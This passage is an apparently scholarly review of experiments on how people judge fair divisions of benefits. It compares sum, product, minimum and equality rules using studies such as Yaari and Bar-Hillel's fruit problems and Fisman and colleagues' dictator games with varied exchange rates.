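People may not have used any formula. In all 8 strict conflicts, the product's option gave everyone 51, so choosing the equal option would have produced the same answers. In the ties, the product's option was always the more even of the two, though not always completely equal. Participants could also have preferred the middle of the three values, 51, which appears more often in the product's option than in the sum's in every possible conflict.

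Neither of these habits can fully explain people's answers. Someone who looked only for equality would have no preference between 1 for every group and 101 for every group, and someone who looked only for middling figures would choose 51 for every group over 101. People who saw charts mostly got the agreement cases right, so they must also have considered how large the gains were. These habits may have influenced answers more in the version without charts, where people found the best option less often.

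A more serious alternative is to avoid any proposal that leaves a group with almost nothing, since a wait that is one day shorter is hardly a benefit. Suppose a participant picks the proposal under which the fewest groups get only 1, and breaks ties by the total. Ranking the proposals in the table this way, by the fourth column and then by the sum, gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the product. This participant would therefore answer every Focused problem as the product rule does, without multiplying anything.

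This rule is also easy to apply, because people need only spot the 1s, which the charts make conspicuous, and compare simple totals. Unlike the product rule, it gives no weight to inequality above the floor. If every group were sure to get at least 40 points, someone following the floor rule would choose the largest total, while someone following the product rule might accept a smaller total for a more even split. The Focused set has no such cases, since the only figure below 51 is 1.

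### Treating benefits as if they had diminishing value

Participants could also be utilitarians who add up what the benefits are worth to each group, rather than the days or dollars themselves. If they think the second 50 days off a waiting list are worth less than half as much as the first 50, three groups with 51 days each have the larger total value. Even a moderately curved value function, such as a square root, is enough to produce this result.

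Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, tested a similar idea in two studies by asking participants to judge how desirable different distributions of life expectancy or money were. Participants were less sensitive to differences at the high end of each scale, as if they thought extra years or dollars mattered less to people who already had many. This is consistent with utilitarianism. An extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a utilitarian has good reason to prefer fairly even distributions of money.

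Greene and Baron then controlled for the diminishing value of goods. They had participants rate how good each outcome would be for an individual, then judge distributions described by such ratings instead of by years or dollars. Suppose someone rates three incomes at 50, 70 and 90. These ratings already account for the diminishing value of money, so anyone who only wants to add up utility should be indifferent between two people at 70 and one person at 50 with another at 90. But participants discounted the high end of the ratings about as much as they had discounted the high end of the goods themselves, in effect treating utility itself as having diminishing value.

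Greene and Baron regard this as a sensible heuristic that people extend too far. They suggest that it may explain the classic objection that utilitarianism accepts very unequal distributions whenever the total is high enough. On this account, people object to such distributions partly because they keep imagining something like money, even when told the figures measure well-being.

An egalitarian can instead read the same finding as a sign that people care about how well-being is distributed, not only how much of it there is. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, list equality and priority for the worst off among the values that lead people away from the largest total. But in one of Greene and Baron's experiments, participants were also averse to risk when a gamble's outcomes were in units of utility. A concern for fairness doesn't easily explain that if only one person's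 outcome is at stake. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, finds that biases known from risky choice also appear in judgments about fair distributions. So a general way of responding to quantities probably plays some part. That response needn't be a mistake, because a person's rating of how good an outcome is doesn't have to match the utility that governs their choices under risk.

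Part of the effect could come from the way people read numbers. *Assessing “Economic Value”*, a set of three studies in *Psychological Science*, suggests that people translate written numbers into only rough mental magnitudes, which then guide how they value money. If "101" doesn't feel like almost twice "51", two groups with 101 days will seem less impressive than they should. Caviola and Greene describe a related problem with feelings, which barely grow when the number of people saved rises from 10 to 1,000.

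Charts partly test the number-reading explanation, because a bar for 101 is about twice as tall as a bar for 51. If people had misjudged only the written numbers, charts should have moved them towards the sum's option. Instead, people chose the sum's option about as often with charts as without, and chose the product's option more often.

Two of the four benefits in Moore and colleagues' survey, years of life and money, are the goods that Greene and Baron used. Someone might well think that a second 50 years of extra life is worth less than the first. That is harder to argue for a cheaper doctor's visit, because $101 is small compared with most people's yearly income, so the second $50 should be worth nearly as much as the first. If participants insisted on even options just as strongly when the benefit was money, real diminishing value would be a poor explanation, and they would be either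 overextending the heuristic or objecting to the inequality itself. Separate counts for each benefit could settle this.

### Did the training on volume matter?

All of these explanations assume that the answers reflect views people held before the study, but the qualification test had given participants practice in comparing boxes by volume. Moore and colleagues can reply that the area chart didn't raise support for the sum. This only partly answers the concern, because everyone had to pass the same test, including people who later saw the area chart or no chart. Comparing the versions therefore can't show what untrained people would have done. The area chart is also a weak nudge towards the sum. Its bars are arranged by group, so viewers have to add three bars to get each proposal's total, while the volume chart shows each proposal's product as one solid box. A single long bar for each proposal's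 total would have been a fairer counterpart.

However, if people had simply carried the lesson about volumes over to the survey, the volume chart should have helped them do so, and it didn't. The training therefore probably doesn't explain much of the result. An experimenter could test this by training half the participants only on areas and the other half only on volumes.

### Problems that would separate the rules

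A more informative experiment would offer options on which the sum, the product, the minimum and a preference for equality all disagree. A perfectly equal option won't work for this. If it gives everyone more than the smallest gain available elsewhere, the minimum rule picks it too. If it gives everyone less than the smallest gain under the minimum rule's choice, every group does worse with it, and hardly anyone will want it. The equality option therefore has to be nearly equal, and better for at least one group than each of its rivals. These four options meet the requirements:

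| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Smallest gain | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 95 | 80 | 12 | 187 | 91,200 | 12 | 83 |
| X | 70 | 60 | 35 | 165 | 147,000 | 35 | 35 |
| Y | 42 | 45 | 62 | 149 | 117,180 | 42 | 20 |
| Z | 40 | 48 | 44 | 132 | 84,480 | 40 | 8 |

The sum rule picks W, the product rule picks X, the minimum rule picks Y, and a preference for the smallest spread picks Z. Adding square roots also picks W, so this problem separates that rule from the product rule, with which it always agrees in the Focused set. Choosing X still fits any α from about 0.54 to 3.25. It also fits a rule that sets a floor of, say, 20 points and then picks the largest total.

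To narrow things further, an experimenter could vary one figure and watch for the point at which people change their minds. Let one option give the groups 100, 95 and 40, and let the other give them 75, 75 and some amount that differs from one problem to the next. When that amount is tiny, nearly everyone should prefer the first option, and as it grows they should switch to the second. The rules put the switch in different places:

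| Rule | Third group's gain at which the second option becomes better |
|---|---|
| Sum, with or without a floor of 20 | 85 |
| Square roots (α = 0.5) | 77 |
| Product (α = 1) | 68 |
| α = 2 | 53 |
| Minimum | 40 |
| Smallest spread | 15 |

If people switch at around 68, they are behaving much as the product rule predicts. A floor can't explain a switch there, because both options give every group at least 40 points at that point. A switch near 85 would suggest that people had objected to the 1s in the Focused set rather than to inequality in general. The experimenter would need many answers, because people often missed the best option even in the agreement cases, where they had much less to weigh.

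Running the same series twice, once with figures in days or dollars and once with participants' own ratings of how good each outcome is for the people who get it, would help show whether people are adding up values that diminish. If they are, their switching point should move to 85 in the version with ratings. Greene and Baron's results suggest that it would hardly move.

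## Surveys on the just division of goods between two people

Moore and colleagues pooled the answers for all four kinds of benefit, but an older study suggests that the kind of benefit can matter a great deal. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) kept the numbers in a problem about dividing goods the same but changed what they represented, and the most popular answer changed.

Menahem Yaari, an economist, and Maya Bar-Hillel, a psychologist, added a question to the end of the Hebrew University's entrance examination between 1978 and 1980. Most of the applicants were between 18 and 23 and born in Israel. Each had five minutes for a single problem and marked the division they thought most just. The list of divisions gave both the amounts of fruit and the resulting amounts of vitamin, so there was little to calculate. Applicants could also write in another division but rarely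 did.

Many respondents probably thought the question was part of the examination. That should have made them attentive, but it may also have led them to look for a correct answer instead of relying on their sense of fairness. Lecture audiences who answered in a more relaxed setting showed similar patterns.

### Dividing fruit by need

Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they care about the fruit only as a source of "vitamin F". Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. They cannot trade afterwards. In the table, Smith gets whatever Jones does not, and the last two columns belong to versions about tastes and beliefs that have the same mathematics:

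| Jones's share | Jones's gain | Smith's gain | Total | Product | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 360,000 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 540,000 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 640,000 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 900 | 750 | 1,650 | 675,000 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
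| 12 grapefruit | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 | 720,000 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

If the fallback is no fruit, the sum and the product are both highest when Jones gets all the grapefruit. Only 2 per cent of the applicants chose that division, while 82 per cent chose 800 milligrams each, the division required by the minimum rule. Two groups of economists and graduate students, one in Israel and one in the United States, gave almost identical answers. Some applicants instead said how Jones and Smith would share the fruit if both wanted a just division, and their answers were nearly the same.

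The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also recommends 800 each, since neither man could get more than 1,200. To separate it from the minimum rule, Yaari and Bar-Hillel cut the amount that Smith gets from each fruit to 20 milligrams. The minimum rule now takes four grapefruit from Jones to make up for Smith's poorer metabolism. The sum, the product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule all leave the fruit where it was. In another version they cut Smith's figure to 9.1. The results, with a tastes version that also uses the figure of 20, were these:

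| Jones's share | Gains if Smith's figure is 20 | Needs (146 people) | Tastes (102) | Gains if Smith's figure is 9.1 | Needs (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 and 240 | 4% | 12% | 600 and 109 | 17% |
| Enough grapefruit to equalise (4 or 2) | 400 and 400 | 82% | 6% | 200 and 200 | 38% |
| 6 grapefruit | 600 and 360 | 4% | 7% | 600 and 164 | 27% |
| 8 grapefruit | 800 and 320 | 7% | 28% | 800 and 146 | 6% |
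| 12 grapefruit | 1,200 and 240 | 3% | 47% | 1,200 and 109 | 12% |

Equality requires a larger sacrifice from Jones as Smith's metabolism worsens. Each grapefruit that goes to Smith instead of Jones deprives Jones of 100 milligrams and gives Smith 50, 20 or 9.1. When Jones lost two or five milligrams for each one Smith gained, 82 per cent of people chose equality. When Jones lost eleven, the share fell to 38 per cent, although equality was still the most popular answer.

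No fixed inequality-aversion parameter (α) fits this pattern. When Smith's figure is 50, someone prefers 800 each to 900 and 750 only if their α is above about 7.8. Anyone with an α that high would also equalise when the figure is 9.1, where the threshold is about 4.4. So if the 82 per cent were following a rule from this family, at least 82 per cent should have equalised at 9.1. Only 52 people answered that version, but a drop from 82 to 38 per cent is far too large to be chance. It looks as if many people simply want equal amounts, as long as equality doesn't require giving up too much.

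Diminishing value is not a promising explanation either. A person who adds up benefits would have to think that going from 750 to 800 milligrams is worth more than going from 800 to 900, even though the question includes the words "the more the better". If they assumed that a body needs about 800 milligrams and benefits little from more, they should have given Jones his 800 when Smith's figure was 20, but hardly anyone did.

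### What the product recommends from other fallbacks

Nobody told the applicants what would happen if Jones and Smith failed to agree. Instead of assuming that neither would get any fruit, one could naturally assume that each would take half of everything. When Smith's figure is 50, this fallback gives each man 600 milligrams. If Jones gets 9 grapefruit, he gains 300 over the fallback and Smith gains 150, for a product of 45,000. If Jones gets 8, they gain 200 each, for a product of 40,000, and if he gets 12, Smith gains nothing and the product is zero. Under the product rule, Jones should therefore get 9 grapefruit, while under the sum rule he should still get 12.

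Yaari and Bar-Hillel also consider a fallback in which Smith keeps the avocados, since they are no use to Jones, and the two men bargain only over the grapefruit. The product rule then gives Jones 6 grapefruit. Depending on the fallback, the rule therefore gives him 12, 9 or 6, none of which was the popular answer in the needs version, where 2, 8 and 0 per cent of the applicants chose those divisions.

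People don't seem to have taken an equal split as the starting point. When Smith's figure was 20, an equal split of the fruit would have given Jones 600 milligrams, but 82 per cent of the applicants gave him 400, so they can't have thought that he was entitled to fall back on his half.

The study's main limit for comparing the sum with the product is that the two rules give the same division in every fruit question if the fallback is no fruit. The answers therefore test both rules against equality but cannot show which is closer to people's views. The rules differ only if we assume that the applicants had an equal split in mind as the fallback. On that assumption, 8 per cent chose the product's division and 2 per cent the sum's for needs, compared with 24 and 35 per cent for tastes, which is too little evidence to favour either rule.

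### Tastes and beliefs

In the tastes version, Jones detests avocados but loves grapefruit and would pay up to a dollar a pound for it. Smith likes both fruits equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The two men are in the same income-tax bracket. If each fruit weighs a pound, the gains in the table become cents, and every rule gives the same division as before. But only 28 per cent of people now equalised the gains, and 35 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. When Smith's limit fell to 20 cents, 6 per cent equalised and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. Few people would compensate Smith for liking the fruit less, although most had compensated him for a poor metabolism.

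The rise from 35 to 47 per cent may be partly due to a change in the options. The 20-cent version left out the division that gives Jones 9 grapefruit, which 24 per cent had chosen before, so some people who would have picked 9 may have picked 12 instead. Meanwhile, the share of people who gave Jones at least 8 grapefruit fell from 87 to 75 per cent.

Respondents may also choose this division without meaning to maximize the sum or the product of gains. It gives the grapefruit to the man who eats only grapefruit and the avocados to the other, which is an obvious choice. The two men would also reach it if each took half of everything and then traded in a competitive market. Someone who doubts that Jones enjoys a grapefruit twice as much as Smith just because he would pay twice as much has no reason to compare the amounts the two would pay.

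In the beliefs version, nobody knows how much vitamin the fruit contains. Jones believes that a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none, and Smith believes that each has 50. A third of the respondents gave each man half of everything. This makes sense if beliefs are irrelevant, because the fruit's actual vitamin content is the same for both men. But Jones and Smith would both prefer the division that gives Jones 9 grapefruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest in reply that each man, if he is moral, should turn that division down because he believes it would harm the other.

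Half of the respondents chose 8 grapefruit, so that each man would believe he had 800 milligrams. The two beliefs contradict each other, so it is doubtful that this division equalises anything real. Yet more than half of 44 economists and economics students, who had several weeks to think, gave the same answer.

Another question ruled out the possibility that both men would prefer a different division. A man leaves an estate worth $1,000 to two sons who aren't on speaking terms. One is convinced that it is worth $1,200, and the other that it is worth $800. Of 62 people, 52 per cent would give each son $500. The other 48 per cent would give $600 to the first son and $400 to the second, so that each would think he had received half.

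*Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel and Yaari, 1992), a later chapter, reports the same contrast across a wider set of cases. When the parties differ in need, people give more to whoever benefits less from each unit, but when they differ in taste, people who take differences in taste into account give more to whoever benefits more. Only a minority would divide in proportion to beliefs. The chapter also points out that real problems don't specify what counts as a need or a taste. Among the health department's benefits, for example, extra years of life are clearly a need, but a shorter trip to the clinic might be a need for one patient and a convenience for another.

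### The same gains and different answers

A defender of the standard rules could argue that the answers differ because vitamins and cents measure different things. Yaari and Bar-Hillel therefore wrote another problem about needs that offers exactly the same pairs of gains as the original. In this version, each grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F, and each avocado contains 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Smith needs only G. Jones needs F, but his body uses up half a milligram of G for every milligram of F it absorbs.

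For Jones to benefit from 8 grapefruit, he needs 4 avocados as well, which leaves 8 avocados for Smith, so both get 800 milligrams. For him to benefit from all 12 grapefruit he needs 6 avocados, and the gains are 1,200 and 600. The other divisions work out in the same way. The answers of 110 applicants were nothing like those to the original question:

| Gains of Jones and Smith | Original problem | Two-vitamin problem |
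|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 8% | 2% |
| 600 and 900 | 0% | 23% |
| 800 and 800 | 82% | 37% |
| 900 and 750 | 8% | Not offered |
| 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 38% |

The list left out 900 and 750 by mistake, but only 8 per cent had wanted that division in the original problem, so its absence can't explain much.

The sum, the product, the minimum, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the inequality-penalised sum all select one combination of the available gains, regardless of how people would achieve it. They therefore give the same answer to any two problems with the same available gains. If people answer two such problems differently, they are using information that none of these rules use.

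Yaari and Bar-Hillel don't say what that information was, but it may have been which fruit each man could use. In the two-vitamin problem, the division with gains of 1,200 and 600 gives each man 6 avocados, the only fruit that both can use, and gives Jones the grapefruit, which do nothing for Smith. That looks like an even split of everything in dispute. In the original problem, the same gains require giving Jones every grapefruit, even though Smith could use them too.

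One could reply that the men now receive different vitamins, and a milligram of F may not matter as much as a milligram of G. If so, 800 of each isn't equality, and someone who follows the minimum rule or the sum rule could reasonably choose a different division. But this reply doesn't work for the product rule, which doesn't depend on the units. That rule should favour gains of 1,200 and 600 in both problems, whatever the vitamins are worth, yet support for that division rose from 2 to 38 per cent.

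In *Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist*, Schokkaert regards the contrast between needs and tastes as the study's most important result. He takes it as evidence against welfarism, the view that only people's levels of welfare matter, not its source. He finds the shift in the answers more robust than any ranking of the rules by popularity, which seems right because the ranking changed so easily.

### Putting principles to a vote

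The fruit problems started a line of research that economists call empirical social choice. Social choice theorists usually argue for a rule by breaking it down into axioms, simple conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. Gaertner and Schokkaert (2012), in *Empirical social choice*, point out that this also makes the rules easier to study, because most people can judge a concrete case in which one axiom is at stake, while few could say what they think of utilitarianism as a whole. They use such cases to study Harsanyi's utilitarianism, a Rawlsian equity axiom and utilitarianism with a floor, among other theories. They treat the answers as one input to ethical argument, not as proof that a popular axiom is correct.

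One of these tests bears directly on the family of rules that runs from the sum to the minimum. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reports that Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel which of two income distributions would make a country better off. The first was 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and the second was 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13, which moves one unit from the third person to the second. Every rule with an α above zero ranks the second distribution higher. The product rule does so because 5 times 6 is more than 4 times 7, while the plain sum ranks the two equally. Only 47 per cent of the students chose the second distribution, and only 33 per cent agreed with the transfer principle when they read it in words.

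Schokkaert and Tarroux think that many students focused on the poorest person, whose income stays at 1 but who falls further behind the next-poorest. Judging this way would break the first of Moulin's three requirements, that people whom a choice doesn't affect should not influence it. Or the students may have considered the poorest person affected, because being left behind is unpleasant. The questions described people's incomes but not their feelings, so the answers can't show which interpretation is right.

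Only about 54 per cent accepted an even weaker principle, that a country is better off if one person's income rises and nobody else's changes.

### Students who threw things away

A questionnaire from Bonn shows the same resistance to improvements that benefit people unevenly, and it also includes some problems in which the sum and the product favor different divisions. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave 267 economics and law students up to ten problems in which they divided a few indivisible goods between two or three people. A table showed what each good was worth to each person, with each person's values adding up to 100. The students made their own divisions instead of choosing from a list, and they could throw goods away.

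Four of the problems set the largest total against the largest product. Here are the gains under each rule's allocation, with the share of students who proposed it:

| Problem | Product's allocation | Chose it | Sum's allocation | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47, 45, 52 | 12.7% | 47, 93, 20 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 40, 52, 52 | 40.3% | 70, 52, 26 | 7.0% |
| 6 | 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% | 48, 20, 97 | 7.9% |
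| 9 | 60, 54, 49 | 34.1% | 20, 97, 49 | Under 5% |

In problem 3 each rule has two equally good allocations, and the figures combine them. The product's allocation led in all four problems, though only narrowly in problem 2, and it also led in Moore and colleagues' experiment. But leximin picks the same allocation as the product in all four problems, and anyone with an α above about 0.6 would also prefer that allocation to the sum's in each. The results are therefore evidence only against the plain sum.

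Many students chose a division that fits none of these rules. In problem 6, the most popular answer, chosen by 32.6 per cent, gave everyone 45, although the allocation with the largest product was better for all three people. In problem 1, one person could receive goods worth 49 to them and the other goods worth 48, and a third good was worth 5 to either. Seventy per cent of the students chose to throw the third good away. Only 23 per cent gave it to the person with 48, which maximizes both the product and the smaller gain, and ties for the largest total.

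Students were much more willing to give up equality in problem 5, where everyone would benefit by a similar amount, than in problem 6, where the improvements were 3, 15 and 7 points. In problem 5 they could move from 45 each to 52, 48 and 51. Half of them proposed this better allocation, and 9 per cent proposed perfect equality. So the students seem to have considered whether the improvement itself was fair, as well as whether anyone would lose by it.

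This seems at odds with the health department study, where few participants turned down a benefit for one group that left the others no worse off. The stakes may explain part of the difference, since those benefits came in steps of 50 days or dollars, while the good that the Bonn students discarded was worth a tenth of what each person already had. The wording may also matter, because the students were looking for the fairest allocation, not the best compromise, and the parties to a compromise seem to have little reason to waste anything.

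The students also explained their answers in writing. Herreiner and Puppe found that most explanations described a procedure, usually giving each person the good that he or she values most. The students rarely reasoned that each good should go to the person who values it most, which would maximise the total.

In problems 6 and 9 everyone has a different favourite, so the popular procedure gives each person their favourite and leaves one good over. If the leftover good then goes to the person who has the least so far, who also values it most, the result is the allocation with the largest product. People can therefore reach this allocation without multiplying or thinking about what the parties would agree to, though only when the parties' favourites differ. In problem 6, 18 per cent of the students handed out the three favourites and threw the fourth good away.

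### Effort, losses and other countries

Jones and Smith did nothing to earn their fruit, but other considerations come in when people have worked for what they are dividing. Schokkaert describes a study he did with Overlaet in which Belgian students divided the profits of two glassblowers who depend on each other's work. John works five days a week and draws 500,000 francs a year, and Peter works four days and draws 400,000. Their business then makes a further 90,000. If their usual pay is the fallback and gains are measured in francs, the product rule and the minimum rule both split the 90,000 equally, while all splits are equally good under the sum rule. But 82.5 per cent of the students divided it in proportion to the days worked, and only 15 per cent divided it equally. When John's higher pay reflected greater talent instead of longer hours, an equal split was more popular, by 51 per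 cent to 37.

If the business instead lost 90,000 francs, only 41 per cent of the students shared the loss in proportion to days worked, and 49 per cent shared it equally. Schokkaert suggests that after a year's work both men seem to have a claim to their pay, so an equal sacrifice appears fair. This again suggests that the choice of reference point affects what people consider just, here in a way that the product rule doesn't capture.

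As in the fruit problems, answers to another pair of Belgian questions, each about four people, depended on the context even though the two questions had the same formal structure. Schokkaert and Devooght had 206 undergraduates divide either tax burdens among workers or public money among cancer patients. In both cases the people differed in one respect that they couldn't help, such as natural resistance to the disease, and in one that they could, such as choosing an expensive doctor. The division that compensates fully for bad luck and not at all for choices was chosen by 56 per cent of the students for the patients, but by only 15 per cent for the workers. Students may disagree about whether intelligence deserves a reward, or they may have been thinking about incentives and the tax systems they know.

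Nearly all of these respondents were students, and their field of study seems to matter, though not consistently. In Bonn, law students were more willing than economics students to accept some inequality for efficiency. In *How Context Matters*, Faravelli found that economics students favoured equality less than sociology students did when a problem gave minimal background, but the difference disappeared when the same problem had a meaningful context.

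Schokkaert and Tarroux see some advantage in surveying students, who can follow complicated questions, but they would like future studies to use representative samples, which the internet has made practical. Answers also vary by country. In *Allocating an indivisible good*, Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007) gave the same kind of problem to students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia. The Belgians were the most inclined to equalise resources, the Burkinese gave considerable weight to innate ability, and the Indonesians looked mainly at what each person had produced.

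## Studies that measure how much total gain people give up for equality

Most of the surveys offered a short list of divisions, so even a popular answer could fit a wide range of values of the inequality-aversion parameter (α). Other researchers have tried to estimate α itself. Some let people divide money along a continuous line, where even a small difference in α leads to a different choice. Others ask how much of a transfer from rich to poor could be lost before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. The estimates vary widely from person to person, and those for health are far higher than those for income.

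### Dividing tokens at different exchange rates

In a standard dictator game, one person divides a fixed sum with a stranger who has no say. Every division has the same total, so the game cannot measure how much of the total people would give up for equality. James Andreoni and John Miller solved this by varying the exchange rate, so that a token given up might become three tokens for the stranger, or only a third of one. Their participants made 8 or 11 choices on paper. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had each participant make 50 choices by clicking on a graph on a computer screen. The computer then picked one choice at random and paid it out.

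Suppose you can keep 50 tokens, pass 100 to a stranger, or choose any point on the straight line between the two. Each token you give up is worth two to the stranger. If you care equally about both of you, these are your best choices:

| Rule | You keep | Stranger gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| α = 0.5 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Product (α = 1) | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| α = 2 | 29.3 | 41.4 | 70.7 |
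| Minimum | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

On this line, equality costs a third of the largest possible total, and the product rule's choice costs a quarter.

Most people care more about their own tokens than a stranger's, so the researchers fitted a curve with two parameters. If $x$ is what the participant keeps and $y$ is what the stranger gets, the curve is

$$U = \left[\,w\,x^{\rho} + (1-w)\,y^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1-\alpha .$$

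The weight $w$ measures selfishness, with 0.5 meaning equal concern for oneself and the stranger and 1 meaning no concern for the stranger. The exponent $ρ$ measures the trade-off between total gain and equality. The rule is a sum when $ρ$ is 1, approaches the weighted product $x^{w}y^{1-w}$ as $ρ$ nears 0, and approaches the smaller of the two gains as $ρ$ falls toward negative infinity.

A single choice cannot separate $w$ from α. On the line above, a product-rule follower with a $w$ of two thirds would keep 33.3 tokens and pass on 33.3, just like someone who always splits equally. If the line is reversed, so that you can keep up to 100 or pass on up to 50, the equal splitter still chooses 33.3 each, but the product-rule follower keeps 66.7 and passes on 16.7. A product-rule follower spends the same fraction of the budget on the stranger at every exchange rate. As the stranger receives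 less for each token given up, people with an α above 1 spend a larger fraction on the stranger, and people with an α below 1 spend a smaller one.

### Where people fall between the sum and the minimum

Of the 76 Berkeley undergraduates in the 2005 version of the study, 20 kept everything. Fisman and colleagues set them aside, along with those who kept nearly everything or chose too inconsistently, and fitted curves for the remaining 45. Two were close to the pure sum, five were close to the product (an α of about 1) and two were close to the minimum. Another 22 fell between the sum and the product, and 14 between the product and the minimum. So more than half of the 45 had an α of 0.9 or less.

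Andreoni and Miller had found more people whose choices fitted a single rule. Of their 176 participants, 14 per cent fitted the sum rule and 6 per cent the minimum rule. Each participant made only 8 or 11 choices, which made it easier to fit a simple rule by chance.

Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, repeated the experiment with 1,002 adults from an internet panel. The participants were aged 19 to 91 and came from 47 states. They were much more varied than students, but not a random sample. The median α was 1.18, but some extreme estimates raised the mean to 3.64.

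The researchers also tested whether each person's α differed significantly from 1. They called a person fair-minded if the data were consistent with equal concern for self and stranger. In the table, the Berkeley students are grouped by their estimates alone, and the other two rows use the significance test:

| People | Sum's side of the product | Near the product, or not distinguishable from it | Minimum's side of the product |
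|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Berkeley students | 53% | 11% | 36% |
| 1,002 American adults | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| The 330 fair-minded adults among them | 36% | 45% | 19% |

The middle column makes the product rule look more popular than it probably is. Only two or three of the 1,002 adults followed it closely throughout, and only two or three followed the sum rule, while 85 nearly always split the tokens equally. Both the equal split and the product rule's choice, which is always the midpoint of the line, are easy to find on a graph.

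Someone who clicked on the line at random would also get a fitted α near 1, because they would spend about half the budget on each person at every exchange rate. Most participants chose more carefully than that. They averaged 0.86 on an index that equals 1 when all of a person's choices could come from a single set of stable preferences, compared with 0.60 for simulated random choosers. Still, about a quarter scored below 0.80, and some of them may be in the middle column only because their choices were noisy.

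Many people treated the tokens as if both parties started from nothing, which is how the product rule treats gains from a fallback point. A token was worth 50 cents, so nobody could get more than $50 from a choice. If people had compared the participants' whole wealth, such small sums would hardly have changed what another dollar was worth to anyone, and even someone with an α of 1 would almost always have maximised the total. This suggests that diminishing returns to wealth are not what made people split the tokens evenly.

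A later study, described in Harvard Law School's *Economic Inequality*, compared 208 Yale law students with other Americans. According to *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*, in the Yale Daily News, 79.8 per cent of the law students favoured efficiency (a larger total) over equality, compared with 49.8 per cent of the adults from the panel. Boston University gives the ratio for Berkeley undergraduates as roughly three to two. In the 2014 paper, only 42 per cent of the adults had an α of 1 or less. Enough people are close to the dividing line that a change in method could probably shift the share by several points.

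### Choices between two other people

All of these participants had a stake in the outcome, unlike someone who advises a health department. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), the published version of the Berkeley study, adds an experiment in which each participant divides tokens between themselves and two strangers, with a separate exchange rate for each stranger. Once a participant has decided how much to give away, the split between the strangers doesn't affect what the participant keeps, so it shows how they trade off one stranger's gains against the other's.

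The published estimates cover 29 of the 65 students in this experiment. For choices between the two strangers, 20 of the 29 had an α below 1 and three had an α above 6. The median was about 0.66. According to the working paper *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, people who favoured equality between themselves and others also tended to favour it between two strangers. This makes the larger two-person studies more relevant to onlookers' judgments.

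These estimates also fit the direct test of the sum against the product, where any α above about 0.47 favours the even option, as the product does. Of the 29 students, 20 (69 per cent) are above that threshold, and in the versions with charts, 67 to 76 per cent of answers favoured the even option. The match is partly luck, because the survey percentages include mistakes and cases where the totals tied, and the 29 students are a small, selected group. But it shows that a clear majority can favour the product's option even when the typical α is well below 1.

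### Total gain and the worst-off against dislike of gaps

The fitted curves assume that everyone is trading off total against equality in the way that some value of α describes. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different model, in which people dislike the gaps between themselves and others. For a person $i$ in a group of $n$ who receives $x_i$, it is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

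The first penalty is for being behind others and the second is for being ahead. Since $a$ is at least as large as $b$, being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. In this model, unlike in the inequality-penalised sum derived from it, people compare others' gains only with their own and don't value others' gains for their own sake.

In this example, the person choosing gets 8 whatever happens:

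| Allocation | Richer person | Chooser | Poorer person | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 384 |
| Q | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 400 |
| R | 16 | 8 | 5 | 29 | 640 |

Between P and Q, a Fehr–Schmidt chooser takes Q because both gaps are smaller. Q is also better under the minimum rule and the product rule, so this choice reveals little about why someone made it. The choice between P and R reveals more. Nobody is worse off under R, so it is better by the sum, the product and the minimum. But a Fehr–Schmidt chooser takes P, because under R the richer person is 8 ahead of the chooser instead of 4, which outweighs the small improvement in the other gap.

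In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) used one-shot choices to separate these motives. They also tested a theory by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels in which people care about their own share of the total but not about how the others divide the rest. Fehr and Schmidt's theory did better than Bolton and Ockenfels's, but apparently only because it often predicts that people will help the worst-off. A combination of concern for the total, concern for the worst-off and selfishness explained most of the choices, including important patterns that neither theory could explain.

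Charness and Rabin (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, using 29 games with 467 participants. People made sacrifices more to increase everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest ones, than to reduce differences. They were also less willing to sacrifice for people who would not do the same for others, and they sometimes punished unfair behaviour. This reciprocity can look like dislike of inequality when people bargain, but it does not apply to a problem about three groups of patients who have done nothing to each other.

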